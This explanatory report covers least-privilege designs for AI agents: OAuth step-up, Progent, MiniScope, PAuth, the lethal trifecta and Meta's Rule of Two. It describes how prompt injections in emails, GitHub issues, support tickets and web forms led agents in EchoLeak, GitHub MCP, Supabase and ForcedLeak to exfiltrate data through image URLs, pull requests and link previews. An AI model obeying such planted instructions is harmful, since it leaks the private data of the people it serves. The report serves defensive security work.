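On Tuesday the assistant tries to delete a newsletter with the same token. The server returns a 403 code, the error "insufficient_scope" and the missing scope, mail:change. The client adds this scope to those it requested before, sends the employee back to the authorization page and retries the deletion with the new token. This is called step-up authorization. Servers should list every scope an operation needs in one refusal, so the employee doesn't see several consent screens for one action.

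The step-up procedure limits access more in the first days of a connection than later on. By Wednesday evening the assistant holds all three scopes, and it still holds them on Thursday, when the employee asks for another summary. Under Model Context Protocol, clients are supposed to carry earlier scopes forward when they make a new request, so that they don't lose permissions they need for other operations. The procedure has no step that drops a scope when a task ends.

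The agent's access therefore grows towards covering everything the employee has ever asked for, which can still be much less than everything they might ask for. For example, someone who only wants summaries never has to give the agent permission to send anything.

Step-up authorization also depends on servers that define separate scopes and on clients that handle a server's refusal properly. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a February bug report from a user of the code editor Cursor, describes having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add a permission. Users who expect that trouble have a reason to approve everything when they first connect the agent.

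### Token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests

Token exchange is one of two extensions of OAuth that allow permissions to fit a task more closely. A program presents a token to the authorization server and receives a different one, which the server can limit to a particular service or resource. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that the exchange can also represent delegation, so that a service can distinguish the employee from an agent acting on the employee's behalf.

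For Monday's summary, a trusted component could keep the employee's full token and use it to get a second token that only allows reading mail and expires after ten minutes. The agent would hold only the second token, and a thief who copied it from a log could read mail only until it expired. A thief who took the full token, however, could still use all its permissions.

Rich Authorization Requests let a client describe in structured detail the access it wants. An email client could ask to send one message to a customer instead of asking for Mail.Send, which lets it send any message as the user. A payment app could name an amount and a recipient, and a storage app could name a file. The user could then approve those details, and the service could refuse anything else.

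Both extensions need support from the services. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that the extensions help when the authorization service knows the agent's assignment and every connected service can enforce the narrower permission.

Sharma and colleagues add that a Rich Authorization Request needs exact values when it is approved. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account, nobody knows the amount until the card company reports the balance. The client would have to request approval for each call as its values became known, and the user would have to confirm every step. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to derive all the permissions a task needs from the task itself.

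### Progent checks every tool call against a policy

An agent's own software can enforce such permissions just before it runs a tool, but common toolkits for building agents don't do this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, and found that they control which tools the model can call but do not check whether each call is authorised given its actual arguments.

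*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools. Each policy is a list of rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow the agent to send mail only to one address, for example. Ordinary code, rather than the agent's model, compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside content, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent replaces P with a new policy P′ automatically only if

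A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, tests the condition. If the new policy would allow even one additional call, it counts as an expansion and needs approval.

The paper follows one request through the system. A user asks the agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" says.

1. The first policy allows one search, for mail from a particular sender with that title.
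2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The policy model proposes to allow reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack. The solver classifies this as an expansion, and someone approves it.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The policy model restricts posting to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
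4. The agent reads the 20 latest emails, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this fools the policy model into proposing permission to send mail, the solver flags another expansion, which the approver can refuse.
5. The agent tries to forward the inbox anyway. Progent blocks the call and returns an error that repeats the user's original request, and the agent posts the summary to Slack as intended.

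Both requests for more access came from emails. The solver treats them alike because it can detect only that each would allow new calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules.

The solver partly addresses this 2026 critique because it prevents the rules from loosening unnoticed, but it cannot help a user who approves every request.

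Shi and colleagues tested Progent with such a user by automatically approving every expansion. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with attacks planted in the data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their intended tasks as before.

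Because nobody refused an expansion in these tests, the low figures depend on the policy model seldom proposing what the attackers wanted. Attacks written to fool the policy model succeeded only slightly more often. When a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed review.

A policy model can also misread a task even without an attacker. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand by people who knew which tools to trust reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero. The choice of policy model also matters, although every model the researchers tried on AgentDojo kept the attack success rate below 5%.

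The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence for limiting what an agent reads, because fixed rules in that test always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. The policy therefore mainly restricted actions. Progent also doesn't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, or one that only changes the agent's written answer. It requires extra model calls as it runs, because a model checks after each tool call whether the policy needs an update.

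Reading can be restricted at the same point. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a proxy that can narrow a query before it reaches a service and remove records or fields from the answer before the agent sees it. If an agent's credential opens many engineering projects but its job concerns one, the proxy can return only that project's issues. The proxy's rules describe an agent's job rather than a single request, so nobody has to rewrite them for every task.

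The researchers tested the proxy in 3,621 trials on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. In the main comparison, the share of trials with a leak of protected data or a forbidden change fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. When they counted only useful work done without a leak, completion rose by about 22 percentage points. In four answers, agents still worked out a protected value they had never received, using clues in the permitted data.

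### MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for a plan

Progent needs new rules for each task, whereas *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already define. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then calculates the smallest set of scopes that allows them all and asks the user to approve any not already granted.

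Overlapping scopes make the calculation harder. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. Suppose a plan has to list events and read settings. Scope A allows listing events and two other operations, scope B allows reading settings and two others, and scope C allows both required operations and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives A and B, which together allow six operations, while C alone would cover both calls and allow only four.

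MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. Let x(s) be 1 if it selects scope s and 0 otherwise, and let c(s) be the number of operations that the scope allows. It solves:

minimise Σ c(s) · x(s), with at least one selected scope for every call in the plan

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since deleting a message counts the same as listing labels, but developers can substitute another measure. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), a task may also have no single smallest grant, a possibility Zhu and colleagues do not discuss.

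After the user decides which scopes to approve, MiniScope gives the agent a session token and checks every call against the approved scopes. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that pass. The user can approve a scope for one operation, for the session or permanently.

The researchers compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes themselves, using model-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. When the commercial models failed, they usually selected more access than necessary. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a request took, while having a model choose the scopes was far slower and cost about six cents more per request for tasks across several applications.

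These tests measured how narrow the permissions were, not how many attacks they stopped. MiniScope can't restrict access more narrowly than the service's own scopes allow. Once the employee has approved Mail.Send for Wednesday's message, MiniScope doesn't check who receives it.

The system also has to prompt users repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use by people with different attitudes to risk, and 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt. Someone who made 500 requests in that time would see 90 to 300 prompts, and people who see that many may stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

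An employee who is tired of the prompts can choose "Always allow", which stops them for that scope but turns the task's permission back into standing access. Zhu and colleagues chose fairly coarse permissions partly because asking about individual files or recipients would mean even more prompts.

### PAuth derives authority from the wording of the task

Sharma and colleagues try to remove most of these prompts with a system called PAuth. The user signs the text of a task once, which authorizes exactly the calls needed to carry it out. Each service independently determines which calls to expect, so it does not have to trust the agent.

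One example is an instruction to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000. A language model at Chase translates the instruction into a short program, and ordinary code extracts the part that determines the payment. Chase then has a rule that the recipient must be the Citi card account and the amount must be a quarter of the Citi balance.

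When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a digitally signed figure of $1,200. The agent passes the signed figure to Chase with a request to pay $300. Chase checks the signature, the condition and the arithmetic, and makes the payment. If the agent tried to pay $301 or pay anyone else, Chase would ask the user about that payment.

The researchers built a benchmark of 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or a recipient or by skipping a condition. PAuth caught all 634. It also let all 100 tasks run without further approval after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones to state every necessary detail. With the original wording, 71 did so and 29 led to questions. PAuth asks the user about a suspicious call instead of refusing it, so a user who approves without reading can still let it through.

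A translation error at a service would usually block a legitimate call. To let an attack through, the mistaken rule would have to match the attacker's amount and recipient. A wrong translation is therefore less dangerous than a loose policy, although the benchmark's tasks were mostly clear and self-contained. Translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service involved has to do its own.

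The system has a privacy drawback too, because each service has to read the task. If one instruction covers a bank payment and an email to a doctor, the bank receives the text about the doctor as well. Services also have to adopt the system. A company could instead run a trusted proxy that holds the usual OAuth tokens and makes the checks on a service's behalf, but the protection would then depend on the security of that proxy.

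PAuth suits payments better than much of a mailbox assistant's work, because a service can calculate a quarter of a balance in advance but cannot predict text that a language model will write. PAuth therefore never counts a model-written value as a match and sends the call to the user. Wednesday's message to the customer would need approval unless the employee had dictated its wording.

### Elastic least privilege puts a price on access

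Parkinson and colleagues propose to make the agent itself economise on access. Under what they call elastic least privilege, an agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner has set, and pays for them from a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h · w

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. In their example the weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests, and s rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the organisation forbids. The agent can see these costs while it plans and can return permissions early.

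In the example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then holds permission to read and write for six minutes at about 14 units per minute, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

In the same simulation, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and a separate ban stops it from publishing what it has read. Without that ban, it could leak code from all eight, which could be a serious loss. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, because a disclosure can take seconds.

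They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on a working agent. A model might ignore the costs, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. The budget would still limit a careless agent, as long as the component that tracks the budget also issues every credential the agent can use.

### When nobody is there to ask

Step-up consent, Progent's expansions and PAuth's questions all work only if someone is available to answer. But many agents run on a schedule or keep working long after the user has left. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that agents' tasks may run for long periods and need more privileges as new information arrives. A refresh token can extend existing access during such a task, but a new scope still requires consent. MCP lets a client acting on its own behalf, rather than a user's, either attempt the step-up procedure or abandon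 the request.

Rejecting every expansion of an agent's access is the cautious choice, and it gave the lowest rate of successful attacks among Progent's fully automatic settings. But an agent with that setting could not finish the "TODOs for the week" request, because it only learned which tools it needed after reading the email. Millstone and colleagues' design can hold a call for a decision and deny it if none arrives in time, though for work with a deadline, a late denial may be as bad as an immediate one. Their evaluation did not test human approval of held calls.

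Approval in advance works well for a job that repeats. If the assistant deletes newsletters from six senders every morning at six, the employee can approve exactly that when scheduling it. Because the assistant's job is then fixed, like a payroll program's, a narrow permanent permission works better than a daily prompt.

An open-ended instruction is much harder to limit. An employee who asks the assistant to handle all mail during a two-week holiday cannot know which customers will write or what they will need, so the approval has to cover reading, changing and sending for the full two weeks. That is almost as broad as the original grant.

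### Why an outer limit is still necessary

Task-scoped access restricts an agent only as well as a person or model defines the task. A policy model may allow too much, an employee may approve a request for more access without reading it, and a user's instructions may be careless, such as telling an agent to do whatever an email says. A limit set when the agent is connected still applies in all these cases.

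Most of the designs include such a limit. Noyan combines task-based permissions with a ceiling for each role, and Parkinson and colleagues have the owner set a maximum. In Millstone and colleagues' proxy, whoever is responsible for the data decides the largest possible grant, and the rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. Progent accepts fixed rules from an organisation, and a task's policy cannot permit anything those rules forbid. Sharma and colleagues treat general limits, such as a cap on spending, as a separate layer that can work alongside PAuth.

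Stolen credentials are another reason to grant access task by task. Progent and MiniScope restrict the calls an agent can make but don't narrow the credential the outside service accepts, so they would not limit thefts like those at Drift and Klue.

In the notation of the earlier bound, let T be the access allowed for one task within a grant G. If the checks work and the agent can use no other credentials, a hijacked agent can cause a loss of at most V(D(T) ∪ I(T)) during the task. A thief with the stored token can still cause a loss of up to V(D(G) ∪ I(G)).

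On Monday, D(T) is a single thread of 12 messages. If the thread contains no passwords, keys or login links, the hijacked assistant can expose only those messages. But with the full grant from the worked example, a thief who steals the token that morning can still cause a loss of up to $550,000. Replacing the full grant with the narrow one would reduce the maximum loss to $190,000, but the assistant could not delete Tuesday's newsletters or send Wednesday's message unless the employee approved more access.

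## The case that the mix of permissions matters more than their breadth

A mailbox assistant may need to read only one thread of 12 messages to write a summary. But if a stranger wrote one of those messages and the assistant can also open web pages, the stranger may be able to obtain the other 11. Some security researchers therefore worry less about how much an agent can read than about what else it can do. They want organisations to forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, even when each permission looks reasonable by itself.

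### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reasons that anyone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to direct all its tools. Removing any one of the three capabilities stops the theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing worth stealing, one that never reads untrusted content never receives the attacker's instruction, and one that cannot communicate externally cannot send the data out.

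According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed flaws of this kind by blocking the route through which data could leak. They can't do that for users who combine tools from several companies, so he advises those users to avoid combining the three capabilities entirely. A mailbox already supplies two of them, because it holds private messages and accepts text from anyone.

### Why a small, read-only grant can still leak

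Sending mail is an obvious way for an agent to leak data, but there are many others. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can pass data to an attacker. A web address can contain text, and whoever runs the site can see every address that visitors request. An agent that opens a page, loads an image or gives its user a link to click may therefore send data out, even if all its permissions are read-only.

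The invented values from the earlier worked example, with its full grant and its narrow, read-only one, show how much this matters.

| Assistant's access | Most that a thief with the token could cost | Most that a hidden instruction could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full grant | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Full grant without sending, and no other way out | $515,000 | $10,000 |
| Narrow grant, and no way out | $190,000 | $0 |
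| Narrow grant, plus a tool that opens web pages | $190,000 | $190,000 |

The $10,000 is for changing or deleting messages. The last column leaves out misleading answers and holds only if the assistant can't use mailbox settings to forward mail automatically. In the last row, the attacker can have the assistant pass on the messages, the stored password and any reset link that arrives, which exposes everything in the narrow grant.

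When the attack uses hidden instructions, the narrow grant with a web tool is 19 times as harmful as the much broader grant with no way to send data out. When the attacker steals a token, the broader grant is worse, because the thief can read the data without the agent sending it. The trifecta also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. An assistant can send the salary table to the wrong Anna with only access to the table and permission to send messages.

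### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, it should not work autonomously and needs a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check.

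The properties resemble Willison's but two of them are wider:

| Lethal trifecta: the agent has | Rule of Two: the agent can |
|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access to private data | B: "have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| The ability to communicate externally | C: "change state or communicate externally" |

Meta's wider wording covers damage as well as theft. An assistant that reads mail from strangers and can delete messages but can't send anything out has all three of Meta's properties without completing the lethal trifecta. An injected instruction could still make it empty the mailbox.

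Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without sensitive data. Removing C would mean letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Each choice has drawbacks. For example, an assistant that ignores strangers can't help new customers, and an attacker who takes over a colleague's account would still count as a trusted sender.

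An agent can sometimes change its configuration partway through a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate outside before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web is still in its context, but by the time the agent can see private data, it can no longer send it out.

The rule doesn't limit how much data an agent can read, so an agent with properties B and C could have access to an entire company's files and still comply. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that it doesn't deal with excessive privileges or an agent's mistakes.

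### Copilot, GitHub, Supabase and Agentforce

In 2025 security companies demonstrated injection attacks on four widely used products. The cases show how much narrowing the agents' access would have helped and how much the attacks depended on a channel for sending data out.

The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's data. An outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot followed when it later retrieved the message to answer a question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Anything in the model's context could leak through the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded without a click.

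Copilot did not need permission to send anything. Ravia, whose team found the flaw, knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Giving Copilot access to fewer sources would have left less to steal, but it could still have leaked anything it retrieved from the remaining ones. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, reports that nobody exploited it in the wild.

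In the GitHub case, an attacker could post an issue, or bug report, in a public repository and wait for the owner's agent to read it and follow the instructions inside. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server and could also read the owner's private repositories. It then put what it found into a pull request, a proposed code change, in the public repository, where anyone could read it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration that exposed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

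A narrower grant would have prevented this leak, because an agent whose token covered only the public repository could not have read the private ones. Removing permission to create pull requests would have blocked the route by which the data leaked, but a coding agent may need that permission. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, proposes letting an agent use only one repository per session. The owner can then keep a broad grant without the agent mixing public and private material, but the agent can't do a job that spans two repositories.

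The attack on Supabase, a database service for software developers, began with a support ticket that contained instructions for the developer's agent. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) quotes General Analysis, the security company that found the problem. The agent worked in the code editor Cursor and used a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which records each user can see. It could read the whole database, including a private table of tokens, and post those tokens in a reply on the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

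According to Pomerium's *When AI has root*, the human support staff in the scenario used a limited role that could not open the sensitive tables. If the agent had used that role, it could not have read the tokens. Restricting the agent to one Supabase project would not have helped, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. As Willison notes, a read-only connection would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket.

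Read-only mode blocks only one way for data to leak. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) names prompt injection as the main concern even in that mode, and advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. Using a development database with invented records removes the private data. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Its current documentation recommends read-only access and limiting the connection to a single project, but a connection that doesn't name a project can reach all of them.

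ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. A stranger could put instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked about that enquiry. The agent could also read other customer enquiries and send their details out in the address of an image. In *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Martin (2025) quotes Noma Security, which found the vulnerability, as saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around Salesforce's restrictions on outside content.

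A narrower query would have been almost as effective. If the agent had been able to read only the enquiry the employee asked about, it could have leaked little beyond what the attacker had typed into the form. Task-by-task systems try to set this kind of limit.

Removing every channel for sending data out would have prevented all four thefts, but narrower access would also have protected most of the data in the GitHub, Supabase and Agentforce cases. The mix of permissions therefore determines whether an injection can steal data, and broader access lets it steal more.

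All four attacks were demonstrations, whereas the thieves at Drift and Klue used stolen tokens to take real customer data. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar acknowledges that the best-known injection attacks are still research demonstrations. He cites an April 2026 Google study of public web pages, which found that malicious injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These attempts suggest that attackers are taking an interest, though they don't show that any theft succeeded.

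### Treating ways out as permissions

In the EchoLeak and ForcedLeak demonstrations, data leaked through a route that had not appeared on any consent screen. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce began requiring administrators to grant this kind of access. Since 8 September 2025, they have had to list the outside domains their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. The agents can't produce links to other domains.

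The list needs the same care as any other grant of access. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* advises administrators to add each address to the list separately and avoid patterns that admit sites where anyone can post content. It also recommends blocking images unless the agent needs to display them from that domain.

Lists of allowed domains had already failed in both demonstrations. Microsoft let Copilot show images only from certain domains, but Ravia's team found a Microsoft service on the list that would contact other servers. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers bought it for $5, according to *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026).

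An agent can leak data to outsiders even through a message to colleagues. Kolhe describes a flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for Slack. When the agent posted a link, Slack automatically contacted the linked site to create a preview. An injected instruction could make the agent post a link to the attacker's site with private data in it, and the site would receive that data even if nobody clicked.

Many permissions to write within a company's own system also let data out, because outsiders can read part of that system. For example, a comment on a support case may go to the customer who opened it. In August 2025 Salesforce started requiring human confirmation before Agentforce adds a case comment, resets a password or takes several other actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason.

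Strict lists also make agents less useful. An administrator can't know in advance which sites a web research agent will need, and McKerchar warns that maintaining lists for many agents takes considerable work. Blocking the ways data could leak is much easier for an agent that only answers questions about internal documents.

### Who can see the answer

An agent can also leak data without an attacker if it posts answers where other people can read them. Kolhe recounts a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, in which a chief financial officer (CFO) connects an agent to a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent uses the CFO's credentials to open pay schedules, which the services allow because the CFO may see them. The agent then posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel.

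Each service checks whether the person behind the credentials may see the data, but not who will read the agent's answer. Avoiding the lethal trifecta doesn't solve this, because the analyst's question is innocent and the answer never leaves the company.

Kolhe proposes to work out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything. If P(r) is the data that recipient r may see and the channel has n members, the agent may use only:

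P(r₁) ∩ P(r₂) ∩ … ∩ P(rₙ)

The analyst isn't allowed to see executive salaries, so the agent's token can't retrieve them. An administrator could get a similar result more simply with an agent that has its own account, such as Claude Tag, by giving that account access only to what every member of the channel is allowed to see.

The answer becomes less useful as the channel grows. In a channel with 200 members, the data everyone can access may be little more than the staff handbook, and adding one outside contractor could exclude even that. Someone who joins later may also be able to read earlier answers. The calculation also depends on accurate permissions. If careless file sharing has already given the analyst access to the salary folder, the agent will treat the salaries as safe to post. Kolhe acknowledges that the permissions need continuous review, and Kolhe's employer, the identity company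 Okta, sells products for this purpose.

Kolhe also sees EchoLeak and ForcedLeak as failures to check the recipient. That is fair, but calculating what the channel's members have in common would not have stopped either attack, because the calculation covers only members and the attacker's server was not a member of any channel.

### Information-flow control

A more general approach is information-flow control, which tracks where data may go after a service releases it. Each item carries a label listing who may receive it. If a program combines several items, the result takes on all their restrictions, and a check outside the program blocks any attempt to send it to anyone the label excludes. An agent could then read private data, process a stranger's message and send mail, but not send the private data to the stranger.

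The labels are hard to use with language models because a model's answer may depend on anything in its context. After a model reads one confidential file, the cautious choice is to treat everything it then writes as confidential. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, avoids some of this problem by separating the model that handles untrusted text from the one that controls the agent's actions. Supabase recommends CaMeL to companies that run the whole system themselves, but McKerchar found that no mainstream agent tool had adopted it.

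### Checking combinations before an agent starts

Supporters of narrowing access at connection can answer much of this by pointing out that users and administrators create the dangerous combinations when they connect tools, so that is also the time to look for them. An administrator could label each tool by whether it reads private data, brings in untrusted content or can send data out. If an agent's tools together have all three labels, the administrator can refuse the latest connection or require approval for certain actions.

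Software can help catch dangerous combinations of permissions. Invariant Labs found the GitHub problem with a scanner that looks for harmful sequences of tool use, which the company calls toxic agent flows. Meta suggests that tools connected through MCP could declare which of its three properties they involve. An agent's software could then determine in advance whether to allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval.

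Checking one agent at a time can miss a risky combination of permissions spread across several. For example, one agent might read customers' emails and add tasks to a shared list, while another reads the list, opens personnel files and sends messages. An instruction hidden in a customer's email could reach the second agent through the list, even though that agent never opens the email. The check therefore has to cover every place where one agent can leave text for another.

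Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a method for checking permissions across agents before they run. The method links two agents if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. To decide which links deserve attention, it measures how far apart their permissions are in the organisation. For permissions a and b, the distance is

d(a, b) = F / 2²ᴰ⁺¹

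where D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, starting from 0 for the whole organisation. The factor F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. The method keeps a link if the largest relevant distance between the two agents' permissions reaches a threshold chosen by the organisation.

In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can make wire transfers and write to a queue of signing approvals. An engineering agent reads that queue and a file describing a software release. Finance and engineering are both part of operations, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. This equals the chosen threshold, so the method keeps the link. It then flags the pair because the finance agent can both influence the engineering agent and approve its access. An administrator who reviewed each permission separately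 might approve them all.

However, distance within an organisation is a poor guide to whether agents together have the lethal trifecta. Two agents in the same finance team might be very close by this measure, even if one reads strangers' invoices and the other can see salaries and send mail. With the threshold from the example, the method would drop the link between them if all their resources were in finance. A lower threshold would keep the link but flag many more harmless pairs. Parisel presents the method as a cautious way to find arrangements that need review, and has not measured how well it works in a real organisation.

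### When a new connection completes the set

A combination can also become dangerous long after the first approval. In January the employee connects the assistant to the mailbox with read-only permission. The assistant has access to private data and untrusted content, but it can't send data out. In April the employee adds a tool that opens web pages. That tool doesn't need access to the employee's accounts, so it may not show a consent screen. The assistant can now send data out, which completes the trifecta, although neither approval looked dangerous.

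Neither provider is in a good position to warn the employee. Microsoft approved access to the mailbox months earlier and doesn't know about the web tool, and the web tool's provider doesn't know about the mailbox. The assistant's application has both connections, so either it has to check the combination or the company has to keep its own record of what each agent can use. If the employee uses two assistants that share files, a single application's list of tools is incomplete.

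The mix of permissions can become dangerous without a new connection. A private database starts to contain untrusted content when the company adds a public support form to it, and an internal folder becomes a way for data to leak when someone shares it with a supplier. An update that lets an assistant display images from the web could also let data leak. The labels from the original approval are then wrong, even though every token has the same scopes. Parisel's method therefore repeats its checks whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

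Even a perfect check would leave organisations with a hard choice, because many of the most useful agents need all three capabilities. An assistant that answers customers has to read their messages, look up their accounts and write back. McKerchar calls this the architectural cost of usefulness, and reports that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too much. The Rule of Two still allows such an agent if someone supervises it. But Meta concedes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for tasks that run in the background, and is investigating whether other AI agents could do some of the supervising.

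## The case for broad access with checks while the agent works

Several AI developers and security vendors would let a customer service assistant keep all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta, but would check how it uses them. They argue first that narrow access prevents the assistant from doing some of its work.

### Work that nobody listed in advance

Suppose the employee asks the mailbox assistant why a delivery is late. The assistant searches the employee's mail and learns that the purchasing team changed the order. The details are in a shared mailbox, the penalty clause is in a contract in the file store, and the supplier's latest offer is in a chat. Nobody could have listed these sources when connecting the assistant, because it learned of each one only after reading the one before. With the narrow grant from the worked example, the assistant stops at the first step. A system that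 grants access task by task could continue, but it would interrupt the employee three times.

People who get many permission prompts find ways to avoid them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at some point turned off all permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

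A refusal can also push people towards tools that the company doesn't control. In SC Media, Michelle Drolet, who runs the security firm Towerwall, describes a typical case in which an employee asks for an AI tool and hears nothing. The employee then links a free public chatbot to the company's shared drive, with permission to read, change and delete everything there. Drolet uses the example to argue for tighter permissions, but it also supports the case for broad access with checks, because ignoring the request led to a chatbot with very broad access that nobody was monitoring.

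Anthropic says customers who use its automatic checks produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic sells the product, and teams that adopt it early may already have been more productive, so the 25% is weak evidence of what the checks contribute.

### Training models to resist injection

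The first check is the model's own ability to ignore hidden instructions. OpenAI trains for this with an attacking model called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red and a group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and still finishing the original task, which discourages them from refusing everything. OpenAI then uses the attacks to train the models it releases.

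In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic is among those who put the most weight on this kind of progress. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he called Claude Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection more exciting than any of its capability scores.

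Developers' own tests now show low failure rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions arrive in a web page, file or email. The indirect figure matters more for a mailbox, and it means that almost 3% of attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the odds of a real breach.

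Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. A company that picks a cheaper model may get less protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a test from the security firm Gray Swan, mostly when operating a computer through its graphical interface.

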